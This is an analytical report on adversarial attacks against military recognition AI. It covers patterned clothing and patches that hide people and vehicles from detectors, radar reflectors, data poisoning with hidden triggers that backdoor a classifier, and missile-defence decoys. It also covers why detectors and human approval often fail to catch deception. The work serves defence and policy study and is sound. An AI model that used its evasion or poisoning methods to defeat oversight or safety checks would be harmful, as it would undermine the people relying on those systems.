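*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing that looks ordinary to the eye but shows a designed pattern to a thermal camera. The researchers adapted a public detector, YOLOv9, using 7,160 thermal images of American streets and highways, and designed the pattern on a computer model of a clothed person. Eight volunteers wore the clothes and, for the main measurements, turned in place three to seven metres from the camera.

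Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, an older detector trained on more than 25,000 overhead images of cars. They compared a pattern on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. The outdoor pictures came from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. Woo and Lee credit the table of outdoor results to Du and colleagues, who used the same heights and the same type of detector, so the figures probably come from that earlier study.

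Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculated how four metal reflectors on and near a vehicle could make AConvNet, a target classifier for synthetic-aperture radar, misidentify the vehicle. This type of radar combines echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite into a picture of the ground. Unlike earlier attacks, theirs did not assume that the attacker knew the angle from which the radar would view the target.

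| Target and attack | What the figures measure | In simulation | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, thermal camera, designed pattern (Zhu and colleagues) | People the detector missed | 86% | 77% |
| People, thermal camera, random pattern (Zhu and colleagues) | People the detector missed | 38% | 23% |
| Cars from above, pattern on roof (Woo and Lee) | Fall in objectness score | 73% | 66–80% in a street, 25–79% in a car park |
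| Cars from above, strips around car (Woo and Lee) | Fall in objectness score | 86% | 25–57% in a street |
| Vehicle, imaging radar (Lemeire and colleagues) | Wrong classifications | 69% | Not tested |

The thermal clothing worked nearly as well outdoors as in simulation, but the test was easy because a person seven metres away fills much of the picture. A drone would often have to recognise someone from much further away. Zhu and colleagues point out that above about 30°C the pattern comes close to body temperature and starts to fade. The random pattern hid its wearer in 23 percent of outdoor images, against 8 percent for ordinary clothes, so part of the effect did not depend on the design.

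For cars, the strips on the ground worked best in simulation, where they could be placed exactly, but the roof pattern worked better outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturbed the relation between the strips and the car, while a roof pattern stays aligned with the car even when it moves. In the street, the roof pattern did about as well as in simulation. But in the car park, one patterned car kept three-quarters of its usual detection score. Cars there normally scored above 0.9, so this one would have scored roughly 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have found it.

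Woo and Lee also tested a random pattern on the roof in simulation. It cut the detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 56 percent to 20 percent, while the designed pattern cut it to 6 percent. By that measure, covering the roof with even a random pattern accounted for most of the drop. The design mattered much more by the objectness score, which the random pattern lowered by only 29 percent.

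The effect of weather on these patterns remains largely untested. Woo and Lee added artificial rain, snow and fog while designing some of their patterns, and concluded that this did not help. But they based that conclusion on the objectness score. When measured by average precision, the patterns designed with weather did better in every comparison. The outdoor tests covered only sun and shade, so they do not show whether designing with weather helps in real rain, snow or fog.

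According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on imaging radar. They explain that one would be attractive because people find radar images hard to interpret. An army that uses these images therefore probably relies on software to read them, and the attacker has less need to make the reflectors inconspicuous.

A car may have to evade visible-light and infrared detectors at once. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single printed pattern meant to defeat both. In outdoor tests, the car carrying it went undetected at several distances, but the pattern worked reliably only when the angle between it and the camera stayed within about 50 degrees. A driver can't easily control that angle when a drone approaches.

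### Attacking a model the attacker has never seen

An enemy will seldom have the complete knowledge these studies assume. A 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article on disguising ships from recognition software concedes that attackers will have neither the other side's model nor its outputs. They will have to practise on models they guess are similar.

*ColorFD* (2026) describes an attack on aerial detectors that requires no access to the model's internals, and reports results comparable to those of attacks with full access. But the attacker must send the model trial images and read its outputs, which an enemy can't normally do with a weapon in flight. The physical test also used a controlled imaging set-up, and even there the colours of the printed patches came out slightly wrong.

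Guesswork can succeed because attacks sometimes transfer, so that a pattern designed against one model also misleads another. Networks trained on similar images tend to rely on similar combinations of pixel values, because those combinations separate the classes in the data. A pattern can mislead two networks if it exploits a combination they share, but not if it exploits a quirk in one network's weights. Designing a pattern against several models at once favours shared combinations, and Zhu and colleagues report that clothing they designed this way also misled detectors they had not used in the design.

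Different models may also be built from the same original. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, point out that large models are few, expensive to train and often public. A military developer can save money by retraining one on military images, but this usually changes only a small part of the network. Weaknesses in the rest probably remain, and an adversary can download the public original and look for them.

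Attacks designed against one model do not reliably work against another. Du and colleagues review earlier work in which patterns designed against the detector YOLOv2 did poorly against another detector, Faster R-CNN, and vice versa. Patterns for YOLOv2 did poorly even against its successor, YOLOv3, so an ordinary software update might be enough to defeat an attack. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that transfer from a public model, but for simplicity they assumed that the attacker also had the defender's training images, which a real enemy usually would not.

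An attacker in this position resembles the Israeli engineers who had to plan against a Styx missile they had never examined. The Israeli crews could at least watch where the missiles went, but if a drone flies past a tank with a pattern on it, the tank's crew can't tell whether the pattern worked or the drone was searching for a different target. The attacker's position improves greatly if someone recovers an intact drone and copies its model, because the results for attackers with full knowledge then become relevant.

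### Poisoned training data

An adversary with access to the training data can use data poisoning, which means corrupting the data so that the model trained on it makes errors. The crudest form adds wrong labels that make the model less accurate overall, and ordinary testing will probably reveal the damage.

A hidden trigger is much harder to notice. Suppose the attacker adds pictures of tanks that carry a particular painted symbol to the training data, all labelled "bus". The model learns to treat the symbol as strong evidence for "bus". Because the symbol appears nowhere else, this has almost no effect on other images. The model recognises unmarked tanks as well as a clean model would, so it passes an acceptance test that contains only unmarked tanks. The error appears only when the enemy paints the symbol on a real tank.

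Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, of New York University, demonstrated such a trigger in 2017. Their model classified ordinary traffic signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. The trigger still caused errors after they retrained the model on Swedish signs, so someone who adapts a poisoned public model may also inherit its trigger.

Unlike the designed patterns, a trigger doesn't require the attacker to find an existing weakness in the model. But the attacker needs access to the training data before the model is trained, perhaps through images collected from the internet or a contractor who labels them. Amoroso and colleagues also mention attacks that probe a trained model for information about its training data, which an adversary could then use to mislead the model.

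Even without tampering, an enemy has some influence over the data, because it decides what its own equipment looks like in photographs. The U.S. Naval Institute's article gives the hypothetical example of a model that has learned to associate grey hulls with warships and black, blue or green hulls with container ships. Repainting a destroyer might then be enough to make the model classify it as a merchant ship. Real models do pick up accidental associations of this sort.

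### The Marines and the cardboard box

US Marines once defeated a military recognition system without any computation. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data.

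On the seventh day, Phil Root, a DARPA official, challenged the Marines to touch the robot without being detected. Eight tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more approached under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

The training data showed people walking, and a somersaulting Marine or a moving box produced readings unlike anything in it. Engineers call such a mismatch between training and use distributional shift. The Marines didn't need a formula or access to the network's weights to fool the system. But they had supplied the training data and knew exactly what was in it, an advantage an enemy would usually lack.

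The story is an official's recollection and includes no figures for how often the system detected people who walked normally. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. A model trained on far more varied behaviour would probably have detected the somersaults. Still, nobody can record every way of crossing a field in advance, and Scharre expects that training data will always miss some cases.

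### What is not known about fielded weapons

The tests described here used research models or prototypes. Armed forces generally do not publish which network a weapon uses, what images it trained on, whether it began as a public model, or what score an object needs for the weapon to treat it as a target. All of these affect whether a given pattern would work, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate without them.

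Some weapons may not contain a trained classifier. In a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre described watching a Ukrainian "last mile" system that tracked some pixels without any sophisticated machine learning. Such a drone would have no class score for a misleading pattern to change, though it could still lose its lock in other ways. Scharre also mentioned a Ukrainian company's claim to have used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, which nobody had independently verified.

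No one has publicly confirmed a case of an adversarial input defeating an autonomous weapon in combat, or of a hidden trigger in a fielded one. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened. Unlike a force that uses dummies successfully, a force with a working adversarial pattern has good reason to keep it secret, because the other side could retrain its model.

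## How a weapon could detect that it is being deceived

A force that discovers a deception can retrain its recognition model or change the target profile, but that only helps with later attacks. During the current attack, the weapon's own software has to find something wrong with the signal before weapon release. Every method for doing this depends on the assumption that an adversary can't reproduce something, such as a secret key, a second sensor's reading or the weight of a tank. An adaptive adversary learns what the check measures and designs the next false signal to pass it, so a detector's record against past decoys is a poor guide to its performance against new ones.

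### Authenticated signals

A sender authenticates a signal by attaching a tag that only the holder of a secret key could compute. Coded identification replies and encrypted military navigation signals both rely on secret keys. Europe's Galileo navigation satellites have offered a form of authentication for civilian receivers since July 2025. Each satellite attaches a tag to its navigation data and publishes the key for that tag about half a minute later. The receiver stores the data, waits for the key and checks the tag. A forger can then use the key too, but the forged data would arrive too late for the receiver to accept it.

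Authentication with a secret key depends on the key staying secret for as long as it matters, and on authentic signals also being accurate. An adversary can obtain a key by capturing equipment that contains it. An adversary can also record a genuine navigation signal and rebroadcast it with a delay. The delayed signal is still authentic but misleading, because the authentication code proves who composed the message, but not when or by what route it reached the antenna.

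Authentication also requires the sender to cooperate. It can protect the signals a weapon uses to determine its position, receive orders and identify friendly forces, but the weapon needs other checks to recognise a target.

### Comparing independent sensors

Suppose a decoy has a 20 percent chance of passing a weapon's camera and a 20 percent chance of passing its radar. If the two errors are independent, the decoy passes both only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But the errors are no longer independent if an adversary builds a single dummy with the right outline, a heater and metal reflectors. If nearly every dummy that passes the camera also passes the radar, the second sensor adds almost no protection against decoys. *CDUPatch* describes a similar approach, a printed pattern designed to defeat a visible-light and an infrared detector together.

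The designer must also decide what the weapon does when its two sensors disagree. If both must detect a tank before the weapon attacks, it is harder to fool with a decoy but a real tank is easier to hide, as with any condition added to a target profile. If either sensor is enough, a real tank is harder to hide but a decoy is more likely to work. With a third sensor and a majority vote, the adversary must mislead two sensors for either deception, but a small drone may not be able to carry or power a third sensor.

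A weapon can also check its satellite position against inertial guidance, since a large gap between the two suggests spoofing. But the check has to allow a larger gap as inertial error builds up. If the inertial system may be off by a kilometre after an hour, a spoofer who shifts the reported position slowly can move the weapon up to a kilometre off course without triggering an alarm. A camera that matches the ground below to a stored map gives a better check, though not over open sea or fresh snow.

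### Checks against physics and past behaviour

Software can reject readings that no real object could produce. An aircraft doesn't jump two kilometres between radar sweeps, and an inflatable tank doesn't shake the ground. Comparing an object's behaviour with what such objects usually do is a weaker check. An airliner that has strayed off its route fails it even though no one is deceiving the weapon, and a patient adversary can give a decoy a normal history, for example by moving dummy launchers every night and leaving wheel tracks.

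Physical checks work best when passing them is expensive. An object of mass *m* and frontal area *A*, moving at speed *v* through air of density *ρ*, slows at a rate of:

*ρv*²*CA* / 2*m*

Here *C* is a number that depends on the object's shape. A balloon with the size and shape of a warhead but a hundredth of its mass slows a hundred times as fast, so a radar can easily tell the two apart. To pass the check, the adversary has to make its decoys heavier, which means a missile can carry fewer of them. A detector can be useful in this way even if the adversary eventually beats it. In space, however, *ρ* is practically zero, so a balloon and a warhead follow the same path.

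### Telling warheads from decoys in space

Missile-defence engineers have worked on that problem for decades. They call it discrimination, which JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, defined as distinguishing lethal warheads from the harmless objects that travel with them (Aftergood, 2016, *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)*). The main American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each one releases a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead by ramming it. The kill vehicle's computer selects which object to ram by comparing infrared readings with stored information about how the warhead should look. That stored information is a target profile, and for about the last minute of its flight the kill vehicle works much like an autonomous weapon.

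The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined whether missile defenses could protect the United States from North Korean missiles. A warhead from North Korea would spend 20 to 30 minutes in space, where the attacker can surround it with metal-coated balloons that match it on radar and in infrared. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy, or give every object a different appearance so that no stored description is much use. The kill vehicle's sensors detect all of these objects as points of light and can't make out shapes until a few seconds before impact. Air resistance separates the balloons from the warhead once they fall below about 100 kilometres, but less than a minute of flight then remains.

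In 2012, a committee of the US National Academies proposed watching the objects for much longer, with high-resolution radars and infrared sensors at the same time. A balloon that matches a warhead on one type of sensor may not match it on the other. The Pentagon chose smaller improvements instead, and the American Physical Society found the system still had only a limited ability to combine the kill vehicle's infrared readings with radar data from elsewhere.

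A defender who can't tell warheads from decoys has to fire at everything that might be a warhead. The plan is to fire four or five interceptors at each object, so 44 interceptors would be enough for roughly ten objects. Each interceptor costs about $70 million.

Interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. According to the physicists, no test up to 2021 had included the more complex countermeasures that a real attacker might use. When tests included decoys, engineers had made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists also concluded, in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019), that the tests lacked realistic decoys. The two assessments aren't fully independent, since Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists co-chaired the physicists'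 study.

The physicists concluded that for the next 15 years the system could not be relied on against more than the simplest attacks. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, cited it again in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026), an April seminar on Golden Dome, the much larger missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025.

Most of the replies from the programme's defenders address earlier versions of the argument. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the study's first edition. The American Physical Society (2022) acknowledged technical errors in that edition, but they were in the section on hitting missiles while their engines still burn, not the one on decoys. The Pentagon's testing office is more favourable than the physicists. They report its 2024 finding that the system, with all its sensors, had shown it could stop a small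 number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures". In 2021, the office had written that the programme's simulations were not good enough to support numerical estimates of effectiveness.

Both sides largely accept that the system can handle simple decoys, but they disagree about whether North Korea would be limited to them. In 2003 the Pentagon held that near-term enemies were unlikely to build effective decoys, as Wade Boese reported for the Arms Control Association. An article in The Daily Signal supported this view, arguing that fitting decoys to a missile is hard and requires a warhead small enough to leave room for them. If this is right, the physicists overestimate the attacker. But American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile states would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested long-range missiles, and North Korea has since shown that it can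 deliberately break up a rocket stage, producing debris that can look like a warhead on radar.

Some supporters of missile defence now expect decoys to improve. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* warns that North Korean or Iranian countermeasures may come to rival Russia's or China's in sophistication, and treats this as a reason to build more defences, including some in space. Building more may be the right policy, but the warning undercuts the older reply that decoys are too difficult to make. Public evidence can't settle what North Korea has, because so much of the subject is classified, as CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* points out. The physicists have the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether the system can pick out a warhead among decoys designed to prevent it, because nobody has publicly shown that it can.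 A defence that works only against simple decoys would fail if the enemy built better ones.

### Training on deceptive examples

With a trained recognition model, engineers can include deceptive inputs in the training. The best-known method is adversarial training. For each training picture, a program computes the change that most misleads the model as it currently stands. The model then trains on the altered picture with the correct label. Because this changes the model, the program has to compute new alterations in every round. In the notation used earlier for attacks, the engineers look for the weights that:

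minimise the average of [ maximum of *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *y* ) over all *δ* in Δ ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's calculation, and the outer minimum is ordinary training.

Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) describes adversarial training as the only defence tested by experiment, rather than backed by a mathematical guarantee, that has "stood the test of time". Its protection is far from complete. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best model he cites classified about 79 percent correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 1.6 percent of its range. Researchers have since improved on that figure. Adversarial training also tends to make a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

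The method relies on the enemy's changes coming from Δ, the set of changes the engineers trained against. Training against faint changes to every pixel does not prepare a model for a bright poster on a car roof, and strengthening it against one kind of change can weaken it against another. No one could have produced the image of the Marine behind the fir tree by adjusting pixels in pictures of people walking.

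### Detectors of unusual inputs

Engineers can add a second program that rejects inputs unlike the training data, rather than making the model itself classify them correctly. Such a program might have flagged the Marines' moving cardboard box as odd without identifying what was inside. This approach works only if deceptive inputs have measurable peculiarities that genuine ones lack.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested that assumption on ten published detectors and got past all of them. Many failed even when the attacker didn't know that a detector was there. To get past the others, an attacker can search for a change that produces both a wrong label and a low alarm score. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the supposed peculiarities are not inherent in adversarial inputs, and that detectors had found them only because earlier attacks weren't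 designed to avoid them.

In a 2022 conference paper, Tramèr proved that recognizing an adversary's input and refusing to answer is nearly as hard as answering correctly. This helps explain why such detectors keep failing.

In the proof, the size of an attack is the distance between the original picture and the altered one. Suppose a detector works up to a distance *ε*, meaning that it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within *ε*. Such a detector can be used to build a classifier that correctly labels any picture altered by at most *ε*/2. If the detector gives the altered picture a label, that label is right, and the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches everything within *ε*/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the original lies in that range.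 Any accepted picture in the range is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, so its label must be right too.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier that is correct up to *ε*/2 can be turned into a detector that works up to *ε*. The detector rejects any picture that has a neighbour within *ε*/2 that the classifier labels differently. Similarly, an error-correcting code, which repairs garbled messages, can correct about half as many errors as it can detect.

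The word "nearly" in the paper's title covers both the factor of two and the search, which would take far too long with a real network. Tramèr argues that the theorem still has practical meaning despite the search time, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data rather than computing time, and the search uses no extra data. This argument is unproven, but results from the best detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees fit it closely. One such detector was certain to withstand changes of a given size on 37 percent of pictures, and one such classifier withstood changes half as large on 39 percent.

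Tramèr then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. The claims made for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. For example, one detector's designers reported 75 percent accuracy against changes of a certain size, which would imply a classifier with 75 percent accuracy against changes half as large. The best existing classifier reached 30 percent. Tramèr thinks the claims are much more likely to be wrong than to reflect a major breakthrough that the designers hadn't noticed, since most of them had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks. The missile-defence tests had the same weakness, because their decoys differed from the target in a way the engineers already knew.

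The theorem shows that robust detection would make robust classification possible too, but it doesn't rule out robust detection. It also doesn't cover printed patches, because a patch's size is usually measured by the area it covers, and the step that adds *ε*/2 to *ε*/2 fails for that measure. A second sensor can still help by giving the software information that no analysis of the first sensor's picture could recover.

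### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. One of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), aimed to build defences that were not limited to specific attacks known in advance (DARPA, 2019). That was the right aim, given how detectors had failed.

GARD's public releases were mostly tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks under varying conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, also lists training materials and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, told DefenseScoop (2024) that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. That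 may well be true, but the state of the art was not high, and the claim doesn't show how often a defended weapon would still go wrong.

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is about attack rather than defence. DARPA wants a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. It wants this because, according to its *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, so the risk to weapons in the field remains largely unknown. Nathaniel Bastian, who managed the programme, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

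DARPA planned for the programme to last 24 months, according to its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025): four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, similar exercises with drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons. It awarded a contract to the arms company BAE Systems on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that the contract was worth $3.9 million and that more might follow. If the schedule runs from that award, the exercises with ground vehicles would last until about March 2027, and those with drones would come after. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

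### What a detector's error rates mean in use

Even an accurate figure for a detector's performance can mislead, because the result also depends on how many false signals there are. In an invented example, a weapon's sensors find 100 apparent tanks, 70 of them decoys. The detector rejects 90 percent of the decoys and 5 percent of the real tanks. The adversary then improves the decoys, and the detector rejects only 40 percent of them.

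| | Before detection | After detection, original decoys | After detection, improved decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tanks | 30 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Decoys | 70 | 7 | 42 |
| Share of real tanks | 30% | 80% | 40% |

With the original decoys, about 80 percent of the objects attacked are real tanks (28.5 of 35.5). With the improved decoys, only about 40 percent are (28.5 of 70.5), and the force uses about twice as many munitions for each real tank. That is still better than the 30 percent expected with no detector. But the commander may go on believing the 80 percent figure, because the weapon gives no sign that the decoys have changed. If the 70 false targets are plywood, the force wastes munitions, but if they are civilian trucks that an adversary has made to match the target profile, the weapon attacks 42 of them instead of seven.

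In a second invented case, only 1 navigation signal in 1,000 is counterfeit. A detector catches 95 percent of the counterfeits but also raises an alarm for 2 percent of genuine signals. Out of 100,000 signals, 95 of the 100 counterfeits set off the alarm, and so do 1,998 of the 99,900 genuine signals. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are true, which is under 5 percent. For half of the alarms to be true, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

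An enemy can change the proportion of counterfeit signals at will. If it begins a spoofing campaign that makes 1 signal in 10 counterfeit, about 84 percent of the same detector's alarms will be correct. An alarm that should make little difference when spoofing is rare is strong evidence during an attack, and the weapon may have no good way to detect which situation it is in.

### What the weapon does after an alarm

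After an alarm, a weapon can attack anyway, hold fire, ask a person or destroy itself. Attacking anyway amounts to ignoring the detector, though the weapon can still transmit the alarm so that engineers can look into it later. It is sometimes the sensible choice. Let *p* be the probability that the signal is genuine and the target real, *B* the benefit of hitting a real target, and *H* the harm done by attacking the wrong thing. Attacking is better on average when:

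*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

In the navigation example, *p* is still about 95 percent after an alarm, so attacking is better unless the harm is more than about 21 times the benefit. The ratio of harm to benefit may be well below 21 for a missile interceptor over an empty ocean. Near a town it could be far higher, and few people would accept weighing civilians' lives against a benefit at all.

Holding fire protects the airliner or the bus. It does little harm if the weapon can circle and look again from another angle, but a great deal if a bomber is one minute from a city. A weapon that always holds fire when it suspects deception also gives the enemy a new way to disable it. The enemy can make its real tanks look like bad decoys, perhaps by adding a visible seam and a fake air valve to each one. If the detector then rejects 80 percent of the real tanks instead of 5 percent, 24 of the 30 survive.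 The warhead hidden inside a balloon works the same way. Even a clumsy spoofer can stop a weapon that checks its navigation signals, because detecting a counterfeit signal prevents the attack just as accepting one would.

Designers can limit the damage by having the weapon reject only the suspect object or signal rather than abandon its mission. If the satellite signal looks suspicious, for instance, the weapon could continue on inertial guidance and a camera. This helps only if the enemy hasn't made every other source look suspicious too. A less sensitive detector also makes the weapon harder to disable this way, but it misses more real deceptions.

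Self-destruction keeps the enemy from recovering an intact weapon and copying its recognition model, and it stops a misdirected weapon from flying on and hitting something else. But it also means that every false alarm destroys the weapon. An enemy who can trigger the alarm can therefore destroy the weapon without firing a shot, and may be able to choose where the wreckage falls.

Asking a person is attractive because people don't share the model's peculiar weaknesses. The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum that no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer take a turtle for a rifle, so he recommended keeping people in or on the loop. He also acknowledged that there may be no time to look, and that a sensor that processes its own data may pass on only a conclusion, without the picture that would have exposed the trick. In the navigation example, a person would also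 have to check about 21 false alarms for every true one, and an enemy could deliberately cause more.

The weapon also needs a working communications link to alert a human operator when it detects possible deception. If the enemy has jammed the link, the weapon does what its designers chose for that case, whether that is to attack, hold fire or self-destruct. An enemy who knows what they chose can trigger that response by jamming the link and setting off the weapon's deception alarm.

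## Human approval before each attack

The case for requiring a person to approve each attack is that few false signals will mislead both that person and the software that proposes the target. Whether this is true depends on the deception and on what the person can see.

### Why people resist adversarial inputs

In IEEE Spectrum, David Danks recommends keeping people in or on the loop because, he claims, adversarial inputs barely affect people. A driver may find tape on a stop sign annoying, for example, but will still stop. Danks expects armed forces to meet many such inputs because they most want to send machines into areas the enemy controls. Those areas are the most dangerous for soldiers, and the enemy has the most freedom there to arrange what a sensor will record. A person who looks at each proposed target could see that something is wrong and refuse to approve the attack.

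His claim fits how attackers design these inputs, which exploit the weights of particular networks. Human vision doesn't use those weights, so a person still recognizes a car with a garish poster on its roof as a car.

Images altered to fool a vision model can sometimes mislead people too. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google made such images to fool several models at once and showed them to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers made more mistakes than with unaltered images. An operator usually has far longer to look, so the effect matters little unless approvals become very hurried.

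### What approval can't catch

Danks's argument applies to inputs that fool only machines. A decoy resembles a real target, so a good one can fool a person too. The wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine had to look real in aerial pictures, and an operator who approves a strike from a drone's video sees only what its camera records. People can use context that a recognition model ignores, such as missing wheel tracks, but an enemy who expects human reviewers can add the tracks.

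The operator's screen can look normal even when positions or identities have been faked. The operator may approve an attack on the right target without knowing that a spoofer has shifted the munition's reported position. People also have no natural ability to recognise a counterfeit identification reply, and the console shows a friendly aircraft because the software has already accepted the code.

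Human approval applies only to targets the weapon proposes. If a printed pattern hides a tank from the detector, the weapon proposes nothing and nobody can object. An approver can therefore stop a weapon from wasting munitions on a dummy or attacking a bus, but can't correct a missed target or a wrongly withheld attack. To correct those errors, someone would have to search the raw pictures independently, which is much of the work the software was supposed to take over.

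The person approving an attack may not have access to the raw images. Danks points out that requiring software to provide enough evidence for a person to check its conclusions would limit which models armed forces could use, and arguably how well those models performed. He worries most about intelligence analysis, where software sorts huge volumes of data before anyone sees them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that AI moves sensing, targeting and parts of human judgement deeper into the system. By the time an operator receives a request for approval, the software may have already selected the candidate targets and which facts about them to display.

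### Independent evidence

The number of deceptions that succeed against a weapon with a human in the loop is:

deceptions attempted × share that fool the machine × share of those that the person approves

The last term covers only cases in which the machine has already failed. A person who is excellent at recognising tanks in general may still approve most of the machine's mistakes if whatever fooled the machine also fools them, or the machine's answer sways them.

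In a hypothetical case, an enemy attempts 100 deceptions and 10 of them fool the machine. One operator has separate evidence about each target, such as a report from soldiers who can see it from the ground, and wrongly approves 20 percent of the 10, so two deceptions succeed. A second operator sees only the image that fooled the machine, with the machine's label on it, and approves 80 percent, so eight succeed. In both cases, every attack would be recorded as approved by a human. The difference in outcomes comes entirely from the evidence, so independent evidence matters more than the act of approval.

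An experiment with radiologists suggests that 80 percent is plausible. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. All the radiologists were trained to read mammograms and could see the full image.

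The radiologists' situation closely resembles that of an operator who sees a picture and a label, although the figures don't translate directly into rates of approval for attacks. Radiologists are not soldiers, some of their readings would have been wrong without any suggestion, and the simulated product made errors more often than a hospital would probably tolerate.

Operators could judge a little more independently of the model by identifying the object themselves before they see its label. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged first were less likely to accept bad advice. Judging first should help against a pattern that fools only the model, but it does not help against a dummy that also fools the operator.

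A second source of evidence is more useful, unless the enemy has faked that too. For example, a soldier close enough to a decoy launcher might see that it is made of plywood. Such checks take time and equipment, and a force with many targets and few spare drones will be tempted to skip them.

### Experiments on automation bias

The second operator in the example shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Psychologists have also documented the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Aversion may protect against deception, but it also leads people to reject real targets.

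In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft in seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the picture obscured. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

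How often people switched answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as the overconfidence of people who know a little. The differences are modest, though, and the rate includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures reliance on the machine more than bias. Participants who got every practice round right switched less after AI advice (18 percent) than those who got every round wrong (over 25 percent), which fits the idea that people with better evidence of their own rely less on the machine.

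In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against visible features of the aircraft. Across all trials in these rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. For trials with wrong advice alone, their statistical model estimated rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

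The cadets also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They suspect West Point's training explains the gap but acknowledge they can't prove it. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

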